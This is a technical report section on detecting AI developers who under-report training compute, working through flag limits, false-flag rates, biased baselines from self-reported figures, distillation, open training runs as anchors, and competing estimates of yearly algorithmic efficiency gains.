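If the scatter around the mean curve is normal, the 98th percentile lies 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit set at two deviations is nearly the same as one set at the 98th percentile. The two limits diverge when the scatter is lopsided or changes with compute, and real benchmark data are lopsided. Scores far below chance, like Yi-1.5-34B's 6% on GPQA Diamond, lower the mean curve, which makes every competent model look a little more suspicious. They also inflate the standard deviation, which raises the limit and lets more hidden compute go undetected, and these two errors need not cancel.

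The percentile boundary is largely unaffected by failures at the bottom and doesn't depend on an assumed distribution shape. But it needs a lot of data, because on average only one in 50 models at a given level of compute is above the 98th percentile. Among the 61 larger models from major developers in the Mertens data, one or two would determine the limit. A standard deviation estimated from 61 models is accurate to about 9% if the distribution is normal.

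The boundary also depends on which models are in the sample. The leaderboard is full of derivatives made by hobbyists and small teams, so beating 98% of its models is much easier than beating 98% of serious commercial releases. A major developer's official model should be expected to land near the boundary even without hidden compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that the boundary describes the models they observed and could be too low if some strong kind of recipe is under-represented. If the sample already contains models with hidden compute or undisclosed teachers, they will tend to be at the top and raise the boundary, which makes them and others like them harder to detect.

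Comparing a model's score with the mean curve gives the compute that an average recipe would have needed to reach that score. Comparing it with the boundary gives the compute that one of the best recipes would have needed, which is much smaller and is not a direct estimate of what the model used. For an accusation, the smaller number is safer to quote.

Neither limit catches a developer who hides compute but is bad at training models. If a company's methods are one standard deviation worse than average, it can hide a good deal of compute and its model's capability will still look normal for the compute it reports.

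### A worked example with an assumed spread

For illustration, we assume that honest models' compute excess is normally distributed in log₁₀ compute, centred on an excess of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This spread is smaller than either measurement by Mertens and colleagues, but an auditor might get close to it by using many benchmarks and a baseline of recent, similar models. A flag limit of two standard deviations would then be 0.8 in log₁₀ compute, or an excess of 6.3.

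About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a flag limit set there would flag about 5 of 200 honestly reported models.

Now suppose a developer declares only a third of its compute. This adds log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, to the model's baseline excess, meaning the excess it would have shown if the developer had declared all its compute. The model then crosses the 0.8 limit if its baseline excess is at least 0.32, which is 0.8 standard deviations above average and true of 21% of models. If the developer declares only a tenth, this adds 1.0, and the model crosses the limit if its baseline excess is at least −0.2, which is half a standard deviation below average and true of 69% of models. In the same example, a company whose methods are one standard deviation below average could use ten times its declared compute and show only a fourfold excess.

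Moving the limit changes all of these figures together.

| Flag limit | Standard deviations above the mean | Honest models flagged, out of 200 | Threefold under-reporting caught | Tenfold under-reporting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 32 | 58% | 93% |
| 4.0 | 1.5 | 13 | 38% | 84% |
| 6.3 | 2 | 5 | 21% | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 0.3 | 4% | 31% |

No row is good at threefold under-reporting. To catch even 58% of such cases, the regulator has to put up with 32 false flags.

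Detection rates are lower with the measured spreads. At a standard deviation of 0.63, a two-deviation limit rises to an excess of 18. It still flags about 5 honest models in 200, but it catches only 11% of models that under-report threefold and 34% of those that under-report tenfold. At 0.89, the MATH Level 5 figure, the limit is about 60 and the detection rates fall to 7% and 19%. If a regulator set the limit at 6.3 because they believed the spread was 0.4, but it was really 0.63, they would flag about 20 honest models in 200 instead of 5.

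If the spread is 0.4, about one honest model in 160 would show an excess as large as Heron's 10. If it is 0.63, about one in 18 would, or about eleven in a market of 200.

### Testing many models on many benchmarks

With a false-flag rate of 2.3% per model, the chance of at least one false flag among 200 honest models is 99%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require raising the limit to 3.5 standard deviations, or about a 25-fold excess if the spread is 0.4 orders of magnitude. The test would then catch only 16% of models that under-report their compute tenfold.

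Using several benchmarks can make things better or worse, depending on how the auditor combines them. Suppose the auditor runs twelve benchmarks and flags a model if it exceeds the two-deviation limit on any of them. If the benchmarks were independent, the auditor would flag 24% of honest models, or 48 out of 200. But in the work of Ruan and colleagues, a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, which suggests that benchmarks overlap a lot. If the excesses on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 (again an assumption), about 9% of honest models would exceed at least one limit, or roughly 17 out of 200. That is still more than three times the rate for one benchmark. An auditor who tries many benchmarks and reports only the most striking result also raises the rate of false flags, and readers of the report can't see it.

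Averaging the twelve excesses and applying a single limit avoids this. Placing all the benchmarks on one capability scale, as Ho and colleagues do, has a similar effect. With a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 0.36 instead of 0.4. The two-deviation limit drops to 5.3, false flags stay at about 5 in 200, and the test catches 78% of cases of tenfold under-reporting. The gain is modest because most of the scatter comes from real differences between models, not noise. A model with a very efficient training recipe will beat the curve on most benchmarks, and adding more benchmarks only measures that efficiency more precisely.

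A poor choice of benchmarks can undo even this gain. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks for a study of small models and dropped three. On WinoGrande the models stayed at chance regardless of compute, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell as compute rose. Scores on COPA, a test of cause and effect, did improve with compute, but it has only 100 questions, so each score had a standard error of 4.8 points, against at most 2 points on the other benchmarks. In an average of nine benchmarks, COPA alone would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance.

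On a benchmark with GPQA Diamond's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 4.8-point error corresponds to 0.4 in log₁₀ compute, as large as the whole spread assumed in the worked example. Adding the two in quadrature gives a total spread of 0.57 and raises the two-standard-deviation limit from a factor of 6.3 to about 14.

Some benchmarks can't be used to flag models. In the data on leading commercial models that Zhang and colleagues examined, scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier did not rise with additional compute, but scores on GPQA Diamond clearly did. By the latest period in their open-model data, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters was about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A high score on a test that small models can nearly max out gives almost no information about training compute. A knowledge-heavy test such as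 MMLU-Pro still separates large models from small ones.

### What a regulator gives up

The right limit depends on what happens after a flag. If the next step is a letter asking for the number of training tokens, the limit could be 4, because catching 84% of tenfold under-reporting may justify 13 unnecessary letters out of 200. If the next step is an inspection of the developer's data centre or a public announcement, a limit of 16 is easier to defend, although it misses more than two-thirds of tenfold under-reporting cases. The probability that a flagged model has hidden compute also depends on how common hiding is, which has to be worked out at the follow-up stage.

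The regulator can cut false flags without raising the limit by testing fewer models. Suppose developers declare between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for 50 of the 200 models, close enough to the legal threshold for moderate under-reporting to matter. Testing only those 50 against the two-deviation limit would produce about one false flag.

A limit that varies with the declared compute is better still. A model declared at 10^24 FLOP can cross the legal threshold of 10^25 only if its true compute is ten times higher, so there is little point in flagging it at an excess of 6.3. Raising its limit to 10 reduces the false-flag rate from 2.3% to 0.6%, again with a spread of 0.4. For a model declared at 6 × 10^24, as Heron is, an excess of only 1.7 is enough to reach the threshold. But about 29% of honestly declared models would show an excess that large, so the regulator has to use the statistical limit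 of 6.3.

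## Are the baselines circular because they rest on developers' own compute figures?

The baselines are partly circular. The detection rates in the previous section assume that the compute figures behind the baselines are right, apart from random error. Most of those figures come from developers, who could have under-reported in the past just as Heron's developer might be doing now. Others come from benchmark scores, which are what the auditor is trying to interpret. Some of this circularity makes honest models look suspicious, and some of it hides the models the auditor is looking for.

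### Where the compute figures come from

Epoch AI has training compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in one version of its database, or 38%. If a developer has published a figure, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise it estimates compute from operation counts, chip-hours or, as a last resort, benchmark scores.

Estimates of training compute from operation counts or chip-hours both usually start from the developer's own statements, so they are not independent checks on the developer. Epoch AI used both methods for Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours, which at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by only 9%, which is reassuring because if Meta had misreported the token count, it would have had to misreport the GPU-hours to match.

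A developer in Meta's position could still leave 30% of its tokens out of its reported figures without contradicting itself. Utilisation of 30% would also be normal, and the same GPU-hours would then give 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about right for a run of 1.4 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence bands (a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way) don't cover this risk, because they depend on how much its researchers had to assume. A figure that the developer reports directly is "confident". An entry may drop to "likely" if an unreported detail could change the estimate a lot. For a small model called MedBERT, the unreported arithmetic precision could change it fourfold. "Speculative" entries rest on guessed ranges for inputs such as training time, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* some use leaked sources or benchmark scores.

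Heron's declared 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore get the narrowest band, from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. If Heron used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure would be far above that band. The band reflects uncertainty in Epoch AI's arithmetic and doesn't account for the chance that a developer lied.

Direct evidence is scarcest for the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The breakdown below groups them by the main basis for each estimate.

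| Main basis of the estimate | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1-405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2 |
| Developer's statement about compute | 2 | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 |
| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison with related models | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
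| No compute figure | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Capability scores can influence a compute figure that looks independent of them, as in Epoch AI's entry for Inflection-2.5. The developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, whose reported compute was 1.0 × 10^25. That is a reasonable guess, but it raises the declared figure because the model seemed too capable for it. An auditor therefore can't use the corrected figure to test whether models like this one are too capable for their declared compute.

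### Imputed points make the curve look too precise

When a researcher estimates a model's compute from the curve, the model lies on the curve by construction. An auditor who adds that point to the data and refits the curve gains no new information but makes the scatter look smaller. If a fraction f of the points lie exactly on the curve, the measured standard deviation is √(1 − f) times the real one.

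Nine of the 25 compute figures on Epoch AI's list were estimated at least partly from benchmark scores, so f could be as high as 0.36. A real spread of 0.4 in log₁₀ compute would then look like 0.32. The two-standard-deviation flag limit would drop from an excess factor of 6.3 to 4.4, and an auditor would flag about 11 honest models out of 200 instead of 5. The effect would be somewhat smaller in practice because Epoch AI fitted the old curve to different benchmarks and models, so the imputed points wouldn't lie exactly on the new one.

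Epoch AI warns users to leave these points out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can. But in the copy of the database that DataHub hosted in March 2026, only two of the four files have this field: the ones for all models and for frontier models. An auditor who downloads the file of notable models, a natural choice for a baseline, would have to read the free-text notes on each model instead.

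Even without the imputed points, scores affect which models are on the list. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used 10^25 FLOP. This search would probably miss a model that used 10^25 FLOP but scored badly. If such models are missing, the curve is too high at the high-compute end and implies too little compute for a given score.

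### Past under-reporting hides later under-reporting

Suppose that developers under-report compute fivefold for 30% of the baseline models and report it accurately for the rest. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share. Since log₁₀ 5 is 0.70, the points are on average 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 too low in log₁₀ compute, and a curve through the middle of them shifts by the same amount. As 10^0.21 is about 1.6, the curve underestimates the compute behind every score by a factor of about 1.6. If a developer later declares a tenth of a model's compute, the model would typically appear to have used 6.2 times the declared amount instead of 10 times.

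The false figures also widen the scatter. If honest models have a spread of 0.4, as in the earlier worked example, the mixture has a variance of 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.70² = 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.51. This raises the flag limit at the same time as the offender's apparent excess falls.

| | Honest baseline | Baseline with 30% under-reporting fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag limit at two standard deviations | 6.3 | 10.6 |
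| Typical excess of a tenfold under-reporter | 10 | 6.2 |
| Tenfold under-reporting caught | 69% | 28% |
| Fivefold under-reporting caught | 40% | 9% |
| Honest models flagged, out of 200 | 5 | 0.2 |

False flags almost disappear, which a regulator could easily mistake for a sign that the test is working well.

Fitting the median instead of the mean barely helps, because the curve still shifts by 0.18. The 98th-percentile boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted would do much worse, moving from an excess of about 6.6 over the average honest model to about 20, because under-reporters would make up nearly all the models near the top. If every developer under-reported fivefold, no method based on their figures could detect it.

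Epoch AI's precaution of fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family could make the contamination worse. A model whose developer under-reports its compute looks more efficient than it is, so it is more likely to pass the filter. In the example, a filter that keeps only models at or above the average efficiency of honestly reported models would keep half of those models and 96% of the under-reported ones, raising the under-reported share of the baseline from 30% to 45%.

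Compute figures that developers reported before August 2025 are probably more trustworthy than later ones, but they describe older methods. The EU's extra duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began to apply that month, so developers had less reason to understate their compute before then, although some may have wanted to look efficient.

### Undisclosed teachers have the same effect

A distilled model's declared compute can be accurate and still misleading, because it leaves out the teacher's compute. If 30% of the baseline models learned from undisclosed teachers, and each gained as much as it would have from five times the compute, the baseline shifts as much as if their developers had reported only a fifth of their true compute. Checking tokens and GPU-hours wouldn't reveal the problem, because those numbers would be correct.

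When Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute, they could exclude only the distilled models they could identify. They note that AI companies often don't disclose distillation, and that even frontier models may be partly distilled. For example, they think OpenAI's o3 could have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models probably trained on synthetic data, but they couldn't tell how much or where to draw the line.

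As a check, they repeated the analysis with the distilled models included, among them Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The average slope k fell only from 0.168 to 0.1625, so the implied excess for a capability surplus of 0.3 rises only from 6.0 to 6.3. But the check covers only the slope, and distillation could raise the whole curve without changing its slope. Both versions of the analysis also included models with undisclosed teachers.

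The data needed to do better are incomplete. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, last updated in February 2026, has a column for the synthetic share of each flagship open-weight model's training tokens. The entry for Databricks' DBRX is still "TBD", and for xAI's Grok-1 even the total number of tokens is undisclosed. In DataHub's copy of the Epoch database, only the file of frontier models has fields for distillation and the compute behind it.

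A regulator looking for hidden compute has some reason to include distilled models in the baseline, because a new model distilled in the ordinary way will then look normal and won't be flagged needlessly. But the same baseline will conceal distillation from a regulator trying to detect it.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

An auditor can at least fit the baseline without any of the developer's own models, so that its past declarations can't protect its new model. Suppose one company built all of the under-reporting models in the example. Their typical excess is 3.1 when the baseline includes them and the full 5 when it doesn't, so with a flag limit of 4 they are flagged only when they are left out.

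Leaving one company's models out of the baseline reveals under-reporting only when it is concentrated in a few companies. If ten companies each built 3% of the baseline models and all under-reported fivefold, leaving out one of them would change the implied compute by only about 4%.

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on the method behind its list, hiding known models' compute and estimating it from the remaining data. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors are normally distributed in log₁₀ compute, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43, close to the 0.4 assumed in the earlier worked example. The largest miss in the published results was DeepSeek-V2, whose compute was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 against a true figure of 1.0 × 10^24. That 4.6-fold overestimate would have been flagged under a limit of 4.

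Including related models in the baseline also affects the estimate. When Epoch AI hid only Llama 3.1-405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the true 3.8 × 10^25. When it hid the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate rose to 4.6 × 10^25. An auditor who removes related models from the baseline can therefore get an estimate 1.8 times as high as one who leaves them in.

But the "true" figures in this test are mostly calculated from what developers published. The test measures how well some developers' declarations predict others', so it would easily miss widespread under-reporting by similar factors.

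### Open training runs as anchors

A fully open training run doesn't require the same trust. If a developer publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), anyone can count the tokens. An auditor can also resume training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases, with a search that closed on 29 August 2026. They class 14 as open-source or reproducible, all of which provide training code and enough information to reproduce the data. The rest publish their weights but much less about how they were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of sixteen notable open model releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

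Only two of the 41 open releases met the audit's criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run, so an auditor would usually have to calculate that figure. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), met the criterion, but its successor OLMo 3 didn't.

Several more open releases came out after the audit's search closed or fell outside its sample. The European Open Source AI Index lists YuLan-Mini and SmolLM3 alongside Apertus and OLMo. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and its developers released the data mixtures, code and a checkpoint from every major stage. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) covers a nine-billion-parameter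 model from the OpenEuroLLM consortium, which has published its training logs but not yet the data for the last phase. In all, there are about 20 possible anchors. Five of the 14 in the audit date from 2022 or 2023.

The largest baseline model whose token count is easy to check is Apertus 70B, from a Swiss public consortium. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the new one on about 2 trillion more. The 6ND formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. A regulator could repeat 1% of this run in about a week with 1,000 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama 2, though it would be expensive.

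Most of the others are much smaller. A model needs more than 11 billion parameters to reach 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, and Prelude, Olmicro and Instella-MoE all have fewer active parameters. OLMo 3's largest model has 32 billion parameters and would need less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same number of tokens.

Heron's declared 6 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore within the range of the open anchors, but the 6 × 10^25 estimated from its scores is not. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which it identified as the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, used about 65 times as much compute as Apertus 70B. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra may help fill the gap. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the vast majority of the model's data is open. With 55 billion active parameters, it would pass 10^25 FLOP if Nvidia trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens.

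Small anchor models are still useful for measuring the slope of the curve. Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models for their main estimate of k. The Olmicro models share one architecture and one recipe across five sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training, and the compute for each can be verified. However, a slope measured on models this small may not hold at 10^25 FLOP.

Another weakness of the open models as a baseline for commercial ones is that they are less capable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight models. Apertus, for example, leaves out restrictively licensed material, respects website owners' requests not to be crawled, and covers more than 1,000 languages, and none of these choices is aimed at raising scores on English benchmarks. A curve fitted only to such models would rest on trustworthy compute figures but would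 imply too much compute for a given score, so almost any good commercial model would show an excess.

An auditor can fit two baselines, one to the open runs and one to self-reported models with the imputed points removed. The first tends to overstate a model's compute excess, and the second tends to understate it if some developers under-reported their compute or hid their use of a teacher model. If Heron's excess were 15 on the first and 7 on the second, it would exceed a flag limit of 6.3 on both. If it were 15 and 4, whether to flag Heron would depend on how much the auditor trusts the other developers' figures.

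## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Even a baseline built only from honest compute figures goes out of date. Methods and data improve, so a new model can match an older one with less training compute. An auditor who compares the two will see an excess even though nobody has hidden any compute. This movement of the baseline curve is called *drift*. We can measure it by r, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. If r is 3, a score that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2025 takes 2 × 10^24 in December 2026.

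*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites published values of r from about 3 to about 60. If r is 3, an auditor can use a year-old baseline with a modest correction, but if r is 60, that baseline is useless. Much of the spread arises because the studies measure different things.

### Typical models, leading models and record-holders

The most cited figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates its result as a halving of the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of r = 2^(12/8.4) = 2.7, which most people round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate leaves out post-training,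 and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. One of the 2024 paper's authors, reviewing such estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter, accepts that this is a serious weakness and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, or substantially faster. With newer data, the paper's interval widens to between 1.5 and 64.

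Mertens and colleagues avoid that assumption by giving each developer its own term. They found that matching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period of their data than in the first. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so r is about 3.5. That is the rate of progress for a typical model from a given developer.

The rates are much higher in the same data for the least compute any model used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, which Mertens and colleagues also tracked. That minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even if those declines took the full two and a half years covered by the data, the minimum fell about 5-fold and 36-fold a year, respectively.

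Ho and colleagues, in the Rosetta paper, looked at models that set a new record for capability when they came out. Keeping the slope k that they had measured on the Llama families, they worked out b, the quality of methods, for every other model and measured how fast it rose. Among record-setting models that they did not know to be distilled, it rose by 0.297 a year, so

r = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

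The figure depends heavily on k. With the slope from Llama 2 alone, r is about 4, and with the slope from Llama 3.1 it is about 20. A low k means extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also repeated the calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, the most efficient ones whatever their capability, and got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

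The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher measured *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a level falls once some model has reached it. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope across levels gives an r of 16, and an average weighted by his judgement of each level's reliability gives 57.

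| Source | Whose compute falls | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Language models in general, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | A typical model from a given developer | 3.5 | |
| Ho and colleagues | Models that set capability records | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most efficient models at each date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model yet to reach each level | 16 or 57 | |

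Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs, so distillation is one cause of fast catch-up. But the record for least compute at a given capability also falls as more models come out, even if methods don't improve. A model whose compute has been underestimated can also set the record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200 because of a couple of wrong entries in the compute data.

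An auditor who compares new models with the middle of the baseline needs the rate for typical models, which is probably between 3 and 6. Using 60 would explain away almost any excess. The higher rates are more relevant to a flag limit drawn along the top of the scores, such as the 98th-percentile boundary, because that limit depends on the best recipes. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of about 10 for r once post-training counts, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says this guess could change from day to day.

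### The dispute over 60 times a year

A commenter under the MIRI post objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove its result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient model that later matched them would look like an enormous advance, although better developers could perhaps have built it all along.

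When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still thought that such a large change from dropping two data points was a reason to prefer the median. Both agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up.

The method can go wrong, however, as it does with Grok 3, the first model in the data to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less estimated compute, and a week of research is not a plausible explanation for the difference. At that level, the fitted trend has the required compute falling by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Epoch AI's review describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over twelve months, that fivefold drop becomes a factor of 5^12, or about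 240 million.

The lines at several levels also cover less than a year. The record-setting models at scores of 30, 35 and 40 all came out between December 2024 and September 2025. Reasoning training spread during those months, so calculating a yearly rate from them assumes that something equally important will happen every year. The commenter also worried that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have had the questions in their training data, and that reasoning models partly replace training compute with test-time compute.

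Scher compared two Alibaba models as a check. By his count, Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23. The newer model scored higher on the index with an eleventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 46-fold a year. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. The two base models, before post-training, were about equally capable, so longer answers cannot explain all of the reduction in compute.

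The argument ended with two forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall (80% interval 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24). The commenter predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall (80% interval 6 × 10^22 to 10^24). A model trained on 15 trillion tokens with 3 × 10^23 FLOP could have only about 3.3 billion active parameters.

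The deadline has passed, apparently without anyone publishing a result. Settling the forecasts would require a score on the index as it stood in 2025, though Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change, and a trustworthy compute figure for whichever small model did best. Few developers publish such figures, which is also a problem for the baselines.

### Where the gains come from

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which Epoch AI's review finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. It suggests that most of the gain came from better data, or that a few design changes help more as training runs grow.

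*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical online essay revised in February 2026, estimates that the core learning algorithm of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes much of the rest of the progress to data, distillation, and engineering work that makes chips run faster without reducing the operations a model needs. It was, by its own account, written quickly by a non-expert, but the distinction between algorithms and data matters for an audit. Published algorithms lower the compute that every developer needs, while proprietary data helps only its owner and makes that company's models look suspicious.

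When gains grow with scale, one value of r will not fit every size of model. In experiments described in Epoch AI's review, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor above 20,000. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying drift measured on small open models to a model like Heron, at 6 × 10^24.

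### Reasoning training as a step

Reasoning training raised scores in a jump, not at the steady pace a yearly rate implies. In a 2025 post written with Google DeepMind policy writers, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

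At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, spending an extra 10% on pre-training would have added about half a point on GPQA Diamond. The true compute ratio was probably about 1.1, but the 29-point gain implies about 260 times the compute at that rate, an even larger overestimate than the 56 times for o1-preview. The broader Rosetta scale puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1 at its high setting at 2.28, which implies 21 times the compute with the average k. Epoch AI's review lists another estimate of about 10 times for early reasoning models.

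OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the gain includes the effect of longer answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of the training more clearly, because DeepSeek reported scores from the start to the end of the reasoning phase. During that phase, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, rose from 10% to 71%.

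In late 2024, an auditor whose baseline contained only models without reasoning training would have wrongly flagged nearly every reasoning model whose developer had reported its compute honestly. Now, if most of the baseline consists of reasoning models, a developer who skips reasoning training can hide a lot of compute and still look normal. Separate baselines for models with and without reasoning training avoid both errors, but each baseline then has fewer models.

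Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in their frontier capability scores sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, slightly before the first reasoning models. The evidence for a break at that date is weak, because the same test detected an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on simulated data that had none. But every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

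Reasoning training may also come to need more compute. Epoch AI's 2025 post reports that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and these rates hold, it overtakes pre-training within about half a year. A developer who then left it out of a compute declaration would be hiding a large share of the total.

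### Drift depends on the skill

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) fitted the benchmark scores that developers reported for their open models as a function of release date and the logarithm of total parameters. The coefficient on release date is the monthly gain in score at a fixed model size.

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
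| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

A model of a given size gained about 24 points in a year on the hardest reasoning test, but almost none on short factual questions or on Li's own knowledge probes, which ask about obscure facts.

Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their 98th-percentile boundaries for GPQA and MMLU-Pro stayed accurate from one period to the next. The boundaries also held for newer models they tested themselves, released up to March 2026. The main exception was again mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

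Li holds parameters fixed, but developers have been training models of the same size on more text. Llama 3-70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 2-70B but was trained with about nine times the compute, which is worth roughly 12 points at GPQA Diamond's slope. The models came out nine months apart, so extra compute could account for more than half of Li's two points a month over that stretch. Zhang and colleagues hold compute fixed, so this gain doesn't appear as drift in their results.

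They also fitted a second model that holds the number of parameters fixed. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52% over the nearly four years the data cover. That is about 0.8 percentage points a month, almost exactly Li's figure. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose from 3% to 94%.

The samples differ too. Li used official releases, with scores that the developers chose to publish and probably some long reasoning in the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested every model with the same pipeline, and their sample includes hobbyists' derivatives, which inherit the pre-training of older base models. A coverage test counts how many models cross the boundary, so a few excellent new releases barely affect it, however far above the boundary they score. The average can also rise without moving a boundary at the 98th percentile, whereas Li's regression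 follows the average.

An auditor should hold compute fixed, which favours the approach of Zhang and colleagues. Their population of models is less suitable, since a regulator mostly tests official releases. Drift on GPQA is probably well above zero but well below what Li's coefficient suggests. Taken literally, a drift of 24 points a year on a benchmark that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute would mean an r of about 100.

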